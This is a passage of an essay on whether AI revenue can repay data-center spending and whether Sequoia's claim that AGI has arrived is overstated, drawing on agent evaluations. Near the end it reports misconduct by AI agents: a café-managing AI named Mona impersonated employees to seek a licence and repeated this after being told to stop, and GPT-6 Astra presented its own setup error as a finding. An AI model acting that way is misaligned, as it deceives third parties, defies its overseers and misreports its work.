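Cahn also estimated how much of the required revenue could already be expected. In 2023 he counted $1 billion a year for OpenAI, $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. The total of $71 billion left what he called a hole of more than $125 billion. By June 2024 OpenAI's revenue was $3.4 billion, which brought the total to about $73 billion with Cahn's other guesses unchanged. He also allowed for "a few more companies" and put the hole at $500 billion, a rounded figure that implies about $100 billion of revenue in all.

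Cahn based very little of that $100 billion estimate on company accounts. He had called the original figures "dummy assumptions", chosen to be generous, and in June 2025 he wrote that his estimates for the big technology companies had probably been too high. So by his own method, the hole in 2024 was probably larger than $500 billion.

### Lifetime, annual and cumulative revenue

The hole is the difference between one year of revenue and a requirement that covers many years. Cahn's $600 billion is what customers must pay over the life of the equipment bought in one year, but it is easy to mistake for annual revenue. TBPN Digest (2025), for instance, compares OpenAI's annual revenue directly with it.

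If the equipment earns money evenly over five years, the $1.5 trillion requirement from July 2026 comes to $300 billion a year. The other three requirements also count while the older data centers they cover are running, and all four add up to $3.14 trillion, or $628 billion a year. Reading the $1.5 trillion as an annual requirement is therefore wrong for 2026, but it would become right if companies kept spending at the July 2026 rate for five years, because they would then have five generations of equipment, each needing $300 billion a year.

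The $3 trillion in Cahn's July post is the sum of the same four figures. It is the lifetime requirement for everything built since the launch of ChatGPT, not for 2026 alone. Cahn adds that a strict total would use Nvidia's actual sales over each twelve months instead of run rates. TechCrunch's article about the post, which StrictlyVC carried, was headlined "Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?" Cahn's own titles have the same form but refer to a single year's spending, so a reader could easily mistake the $3 trillion for the 2026 requirement, which he calculated at half that.

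### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI finished November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The figure had barely changed in two months and was 20% below what the company had hoped for. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) had already corrected earlier, higher reports. AI stocks fell on the news, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

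Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion as of 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company calculates this figure by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year. Its actual revenue from July to September was $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year.

Using the higher figure for Anthropic, the two companies bring in $131 billion a year, about 21% of the $628 billion in the five-year example. The whole industry's share must be higher, because the total leaves out the AI revenue of Google, Microsoft and Meta, and whatever startups add to the price when they resell a model's work. Much of the newest equipment also isn't running yet. The gap has narrowed as a proportion. OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 was 0.5% of Cahn's requirement at the time, while $131 billion is 7.6%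 of $1.72 trillion. In dollars, though, the gap has grown from $199 billion to about $1.6 trillion.

Anthropic has to keep growing to pay its bills. EconoTimes reports that it has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion, or 87% of its current revenue run rate, falls due in the year after September 2026, and some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was far larger, at $13.5 billion.

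### Railroads and old chips

One of the main replies to Cahn's first post was that GPUs are like railroads, because investors lay the track before the trains and towns arrive. Cahn agrees that the uses will come, but he doubts that investors in GPUs will get their money back. Railroad investors also lost a great deal of money. A company that owns the line between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge high fares because few others can build one, while anyone with enough capital can open a data center and rent out GPUs by the hour. Data centers, like airlines, have high upfront costs but spend little to serve each additional customer, so Cahn expects competition to push prices down towards that lower cost.

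GPUs also lose value faster than railroad track. In 2024 Cahn gave the example of Nvidia's new B100 chip, which he described as 2.5 times as powerful as the H100 for 25% more money. That is twice the computing power per dollar, so a company that had paid full price for H100s would be competing with others that had paid half as much for the same computing power. If equipment earned revenue for three years instead of five, the July requirement would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion a year.

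So far, the shortage of computing has lasted longer than Cahn expected. In 2023 he predicted a glut, and in 2024 he wrote that GPUs had become fairly easy to get, although he expected another shortage when the B100 arrived. *Deep|LLM 2026*, an investment newsletter (FundaAI, 2026), reported in January 2026 that long-horizon agents had raised demand for computing and that the effect was already visible in prices. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing last quarter also suggests that capacity was scarce. On TBPN (2026), a technology talk show, Tae Kim posed a "what if" in which companies renting out GPUs earn margins of 60 to 80%. Margins near that level would be hard to reconcile with Cahn's comparison to airlines.

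When computing power is scarce, owners can rent out old chips for more money and for longer, which weakens the argument about depreciation. Scarcity also makes new data centers more expensive. Cahn wrote in July that bottlenecks and construction costs had sharply raised the revenue required for each gigawatt of capacity (data centers are usually measured by the power they draw). Scarcity therefore benefits companies that built early, but those building now need even more revenue to break even.

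### Is the demand real?

Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that the chips are in use. "There's no dark GPUs", he said on The a16z Show, alluding to the "dark" fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid during the dot-com boom and left unused for years. This is a good reply to the claim that data centers are standing empty, but Cahn's question is about what customers pay, and a company can keep its chips busy by selling below cost. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post from July, argues that AI companies had been inflating demand with subsidies they could no longer afford.

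Coding agents are better evidence that customers will pay. In June 2025 Cahn estimated that all AI coding products had run-rate revenue of about $3 billion. Thirteen months later, when Anthropic's alone was rumoured to be $60 billion, he wrote that everyone should "stand in awe" of the company's growth and that AI coding had made it clearer how data centers could be paid for. But in the same post he raised his estimate of the revenue needed to $1.5 trillion, because spending had also grown.

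A reader made a broader objection in a comment on *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, which Cahn published after GPT-5 came out in 2025. The reader assumed that agents would save 1% of the world's $55 trillion wage bill and add 3% to its $110 trillion of output, gains worth about $3.9 trillion a year. AI companies would have to collect about a sixth of that to bring in $628 billion, or nearly half to bring in the $1.72 trillion a year they would eventually need at the current rate of spending. A sixth seems possible, but half would be difficult in a competitive market, where customers usually keep most of the savings from a new technology.

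### Other warnings of a bubble

Cahn recalls that very few people were discussing the question when he first raised it. By 2026 many others were, and some used different numbers. Analysts at Goldman Sachs expect companies to spend $7 trillion to $8 trillion on AI. They concluded that even all the existing profits AI companies could take over, such as those in advertising, wouldn't repay that much, so they think AI has to create new economic activity.

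Circular deals, in which a supplier finances its own customer, were another worry. In 2025 Nvidia said it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would in turn buy hundreds of billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips, as GamesBeat reported. Casado answered on the Latent Space podcast that, circular or not, the customer will actually use the GPUs. Cahn's formula handles these deals well because the chip purchases raise Nvidia's sales and therefore the requirement, but an investment from Nvidia doesn't count as revenue from end customers. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November doesn't count either, though it happens to equal the company's run rate.

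Someone also has to finance the spending until the revenue arrives. Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would exceed their cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at that pace. Cahn's 2025 post had already described a "debt-fueled" second push, led by Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave. Debt makes the timing of revenue more important, because lenders expect payment on schedule even if customers come a few years late.

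### Cahn and Grady on AGI

Cahn's posts about revenue also discuss AGI. In 2024 he warned of a "delusion" that everyone would get rich quickly because AGI was coming tomorrow and GPUs were the only resource worth stockpiling. In 2025 he argued that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments then being proposed for the next decade, which included data centers drawing 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He thought the probability of AGI implied by the spending was diverging from the probability implied by what scientists believed. He also suggested that the rush to scale up language models might delay AGI by drawing researchers out of universities and away from unpopular ideas.

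In *AI in 2026*, published in December 2025, Cahn predicted a "Year of Delays" for both data centers and AGI. He expected construction to fall behind because suppliers hadn't expanded fast enough. TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital expenditure by only 10%. Generators, cooling units and skilled workers could also run short. He also described a new consensus that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest, and he expected this view to spread beyond Silicon Valley in 2026.

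Grady and Huang contradicted Cahn within weeks. In the subtitle of their essay, Sequoia told founders that their "dreams for 2030 just became possible for 2026". Forecasts of AGI then moved earlier during 2026, so Cahn was wrong about the direction of opinion. Whether he was wrong about AGI itself depends on the definition. He never defines it, but he writes of a "new godlike intelligence", which is far more than an agent that can find a job candidate. By that standard, AGI hadn't arrived in January 2026, and Grady and Huang didn't claim it had. It is less clear whether construction ran late. Nvidia's data-center sales more than doubled in a year, but that doesn't rule out delays, because companies can buy chips and leave them in a warehouse, which Cahn had named as the telltale sign of delays.

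The second half of Cahn's prediction is much closer to Grady's view. Cahn expected adoption of AI to keep rising and startups to begin growing from nothing to $1 billion in revenue. He wrote that many of the best already earned more than $1 million per employee, and that companies that had struggled to build their own AI tools would turn to startups. In June 2025 he praised Harvey and OpenEvidence, which are both on Grady and Huang's list of agents for hire. He thinks overbuilding would help such companies by making computing cheaper, and would mainly harm investors.

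Grady's claim is about what agents can do and Cahn's is about who keeps the money, so AGI in Grady's sense could arrive while the people who fund data centers lose money. If an agent can do a recruiter's search and new chips halve the cost of the computing it needs, the agent works as well as before, and the startup selling it can lower its price or keep a larger profit. But the owner of the older chips has to halve the rent to keep the startup's business and may never recover what the chips cost.

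Cahn's requirement looks less outlandish next to the size of Grady's market, though that size doesn't show that the requirement will be met. The $628 billion a year in the five-year example is 3 to 6% of the $10 trillion to $20 trillion services market from the briefing that Beliūnas describes, and $1.72 trillion a year would be 9 to 17%. If agents replaced that much paid work and their prices didn't fall too far, their revenue could cover the cost of the data centers.

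By July 2026 Cahn's view had moved closer to Grady's. He wrote that spending on data centers had sped up again that year and attributed this to the abilities of long-horizon agents, though he didn't call them AGI. In August he discussed the payback from this spending on Big Technology Podcast. According to the episode description, the pursuit of AGI is driving companies to keep spending. Two consecutive chapters of the episode are titled "Does the spending require AGI?" and "Why AGI may be further away".

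## Whether investors' stories inflate what AI can do

Startups that sell an agent's work, and the funds that own part of those startups, do better if people believe the agent can do a whole job. Critics make four charges against announcements like Grady and Huang's: the writers profit if readers believe them, their definition of AGI is so loose that almost any system could meet it, they offer a chosen anecdote instead of measurements, and job titles such as "Associate" overstate what the products can do.

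Few people replied to the essay directly, so most of these arguments come from disputes over similar claims. The clearest direct reply, Lewis Liu's *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared eight days after the essay in the London newspaper City AM. Liu describes showing several AI models a screenshot of the Wikipedia page on that month's crisis over Greenland. They all answered that it was fabricated, and when he cited news reports, ChatGPT 5.2 replied that he should relax. He also cites research showing that models' outputs reflect their makers' politics, and he complains that models make up facts that should be fixed, such as a customer's shirt size.

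The Greenland test is Liu's best point, because an AI that can "figure things out" should have checked the news, especially with its most thorough research mode on. But it is one user's anecdote, the same kind of evidence as the essay's recruiting story. Political leanings are a weaker objection, since people have them too and we don't usually consider them less intelligent for it. Liu is a venture investor himself, and he expects current systems to add trillions of dollars to the economy. He would call them "Artificial Narrow Intelligence" because he thinks the name AGI encourages people to trust them blindly.

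### What Sequoia stood to gain

Grady and Huang name eight specialised companies whose products supposedly do a professional's job. Sequoia had invested in all eight: Harvey (law), OpenEvidence (medicine), XBOW (security testing), Traversal (keeping online services running), Day AI (sales), Juicebox (recruiting), Harmonic (mathematics) and Ricursive (chip design). Juicebox is the most awkward case because the essay's long example is a recruiting search, which helps to sell Juicebox whichever agent ran it. Liu's quotation of the list also includes Legora, a competitor of Harvey. Sequoia's page doesn't mention Legora, so either Liu misquoted the list or Sequoia changed it.

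Sequoia also had stakes in OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok. Four days after the essay came out, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI backer Sequoia Capital in talks to join Anthropic’s proposed $25B megaround* (2026) reported that Sequoia was about to invest in Anthropic, whose Claude Code had convinced Grady that AGI had arrived. According to The Decoder, this was Sequoia's first investment in Anthropic, and an unusual one because venture firms normally avoid backing competitors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) confirmed that the deal closed in February, and in May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed Sequoia among the four firms leading Anthropic's next round. When Anthropic went public in November, its shares rose 17% on the first day, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

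Sequoia's existing stakes are a stronger reason for suspicion than the essay's timing. The timing looks bad, but an investor about to buy shares usually wants a low price, and praising Claude Code could only have raised Anthropic's. Sequoia also competes to be chosen by founders, the essay's intended readers, and telling them that their 2030 dreams are now possible is useful advertising. The Information describes how the firm passed on the chip startup Etched in 2023 and later courted it intensively, with Grady and Huang joining one of its founders on a flight.

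The essay says "We are investors" under the heading "Blissfully Unencumbered by the Details", but never mentions that Sequoia owns part of the companies it praises. Sequoia lists its investments on its website, but a scientific journal would normally expect authors to declare them alongside the claim. The essay thanks ten people for reviewing drafts, including Noam Brown, Isa Fulford and Nick Turley of OpenAI, Sholto Douglas and Ben Mann of Anthropic, and Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, another Sequoia investment. These reviewers know a great deal about agents, but they also had reasons to like the conclusion.

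### The 31-fold rise in valuations

Grady told Boston College's investment committee of an average 31-fold rise across seven deals within a month. The rise shows how much money can depend on investors' expectations. Beliūnas connects the figure with what Sequoia calls "two-step" deals.

No startup's product gets 31 times better in a month, so the figure mostly measures a change in what investors would pay. Sequoia may have got a low first price because founders wanted its name, or the later investors may have paid too much. They may also have paid more because Sequoia had already invested, in which case the rise partly reflects Sequoia's influence.

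A single company can also skew an average of seven. If six of the valuations rose fivefold and the seventh rose 187-fold, the average would still be 31. A valuation also normally includes the new money. If investors value a startup at $20 million, and a month later it raises $100 million at a valuation of $620 million, the valuation has risen 31-fold, but the earlier shares are now worth $520 million, a 26-fold gain. Even that gain is unrealized until somebody buys the shares. The figure is good evidence that Sequoia can get into deals early and cheaply, which is what an endowment wants to know, but very weak evidence about what the agents can do.

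Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, business scholars at the University of Maryland, studied 58 technologies for *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). They trace bubbles to four conditions: uncertainty about how a technology will make money, "pure-play" companies that depend on it alone, inexperienced investors, and a story that leads many people to expect the same future. A story moves prices most while the uncertainty is high, because nobody can check it against profits yet. "AGI is here" works well as such a story, and Anthropic's stock market listing gave inexperienced investors a pure play to buy. But a bubble can form around a technology that works. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America lost more than 90% of their value after 1929, and radio still spread to almost every American home.

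The blogger treeofwoe, who supports the essay, describes much the same mechanism in *Well, That Happened Fast*, arguing that Sequoia's opinion matters because other venture firms follow it and because companies it backed make up more than 20% of the Nasdaq's value. In early February 2026, software companies lost about $300 billion in market value after Anthropic released plugins for legal and compliance work, with Thomson Reuters falling 18%. Treeofwoe concedes that elite opinion could have persuaded investors to sell, but thinks it more likely that they were reacting to products that already worked. Share prices would fall in either case, so the crash doesn't show which explanation is right.

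### A definition almost any system can meet

The easiest charge to prove is that AGI is loosely defined. Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, dates it to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, because the model did well on many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Sequoia dates it to November 2025. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked whether AI could match most human experts across most of the intellectual work people do on computers, and answered "almost". All three could agree on what every model can do and still give dates six years apart. *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that new definitions of ambiguous terms can spur progress but mislead the public.

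The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that companies present AGI as the next step for language models with "little proof, beyond speculation" of how big the step is. About two weeks after Sequoia's essay, an essay in the journal *Nature* also declared that AGI exists. In response, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. This objection applies less well to Grady and Huang, who barely mention benchmarks and care about real-world flexibility but didn't measure it.

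Grady and Huang stated their definition and admitted it was imprecise, so a careful reader wouldn't be misled. Someone who saw only the headline could easily be misled, because people usually take "AGI" to mean much more than an agent that can change its approach when a search fails.

### The anecdote and the measurements

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a viral essay about telling AI what to build and coming back to finished work. Pavón objects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the evidence is "almost entirely personal". Grady and Huang's recruiting story has the same weakness. They could choose which story to tell, so it shows what an agent can do when it works well, but not how often that happens.

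Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested AI on its own work. In a first, informal attempt in early 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried to get agents to do his job, and they failed every task. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a larger test in October, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Six models each got about as much context as a new hire would, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

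Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that the work on each task would still have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

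The newest round, in November, had the same result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data center. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to notice its own mistakes. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's Fable gained 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's Astra gained none.

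Epoch's test is harsh in some ways. Few employers would judge a new hire on a single attempt without feedback, and the people who set the standard had their own jobs at stake. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and its staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep producing failures even as AI improves. But the results still show how the recruiting story can be true and unrepresentative. A model that meets two-thirds of the requirements will produce plenty of impressive work, but a person still has to find the requirements it missed.

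### Job titles and whole jobs

Grady and Huang say Harvey's agents "function as an Associate". The best public test of Harvey itself is an old one from February 2025, when the testing company Vals AI compared legal products with lawyers on separate tasks. Harvey scored 94.8% on answering questions about documents, well above the lawyers, but the lawyers were better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract). Harvey was already better than lawyers at part of an associate's work, but an associate also has to work out what the client needs and take responsibility for the advice.

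A much newer test covers law and two other fields on the essay's list, cybersecurity and chip design. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built 206 tasks in 11 fields with help from 14 specialised data companies. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering, a field where agents are supposed to be strongest. They chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can do most jobs. They also tested general models rather than products like Harvey's, which might score higher because of their harnesses.

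Grady and Huang describe GPT-5.2 and Claude as AI researchers, which looks premature. An October 2026 Epoch AI article on whether AI could automate AI research and development is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise."

In October 2025, Scale AI tested agents on real freelance projects. Manus, whose harness Grady and Huang praise, did best but completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the quality a client would accept and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. The test came a month before Opus 4.5, so it can't refute a claim that agents crossed a threshold in November, but it does show how much they had to improve to do so.

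Running a business is closer to a whole job than any of these tasks. Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run café in Stockholm, also put an AI called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Wiblin reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning, and when it ordered too many toilet seats, it sold the extras as merchandise. The café's AI manager, Mona, made up a floor plan for an outdoor seating application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name, which would probably get a human manager fired.

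AI agents are improving even at messy work, where Wiblin says they have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure." Vending-Bench 2 has models run a simulated vending machine business that starts with $500. Over a year of model improvements, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player could make more than $60,000.

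Many employers don't need a whole job done, though. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults, and 20% said AI now handles at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. That fits Grady and Huang's idea of hiring an agent quite well, if "hire" means giving it a task. But the work is often only adequate. In an MIT study described by Fortune (2026), AI's work in late 2025 was usable without edits in about 65% of tasks, but the chance of "superior" work never rose above 50%. It would be fair to say that such a product does some of an associate's tasks, but "functions as an Associate" is an overstatement.

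### Why an interested speaker can still be right

Having something to gain affects what people choose to say, but it doesn't make what they say false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neutral expert had a 90% chance of announcing AGI if agents were good enough and a 10% chance if they weren't. A reader who thought the two cases equally likely should be 90% confident that agents are good enough after hearing the announcement. If an investor's chances were 90% and 60%, the odds would be 90 to 60, and the reader should be only 60% confident. The investor's announcement is therefore weak evidence for the claim, not evidence against it.

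Grady and Huang also wrote things that pure salesmen wouldn't. They admitted that agents still fail, and their one numerical forecast predicted slower progress than has occurred. Sequoia had also just published Cahn's prediction that AGI would be delayed, so the firm wasn't requiring a single view. Cahn's argument threatens the value of Sequoia's largest investments, and a firm interested only in promoting them would have had little reason to publish it, although a cynic could reply that publishing both predictions lets the firm later point to whichever came true.

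The leaders of AI companies have at least as much to gain as Sequoia, yet their predictions have been surprisingly good. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. He found that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18.

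| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
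| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The July revenue figure may be too high, given the later correction to OpenAI's numbers, but the two companies had clearly passed $90 billion by November. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who invests in AI, was one of the few people to predict it. Gary Marcus, one of the critics who answered the Nature essay, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

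Todd scored no venture capitalists, so his results don't directly show that Grady and Huang are reliable. Company leaders see their models months before anyone else, an advantage investors mostly lack. Most of the measures in the table also cover areas where AI improves fastest. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect so far on GDP and employment, which are closer to what the job titles imply. The story that AI's abilities are growing quickly if anything understated the growth, but the evidence didn't yet support the story that agents can already fill professional jobs.

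### A version that somebody could check

Grady and Huang could have made a claim about a particular job, with a comparison and a deadline. For example, they could have predicted that by the end of 2026 Juicebox's agent would fill vacancies as often as human recruiters do, at half the fee. A test could enlist 200 employers with an open position and randomly assign half to the agent and half to recruiters. A search would succeed only if the candidate took the job and was still there six months later, not if it produced only a shortlist or a draft email.

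If about half the searches succeeded, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between the two groups, so the trial would detect only fairly large differences. An employer would still learn far more from it than from one search that took 31 minutes. To support the word "general", the authors would need similar trials for the other jobs on their list, run by someone with no stake in the companies, and they would have to say in advance how many failures would make them withdraw the claim.
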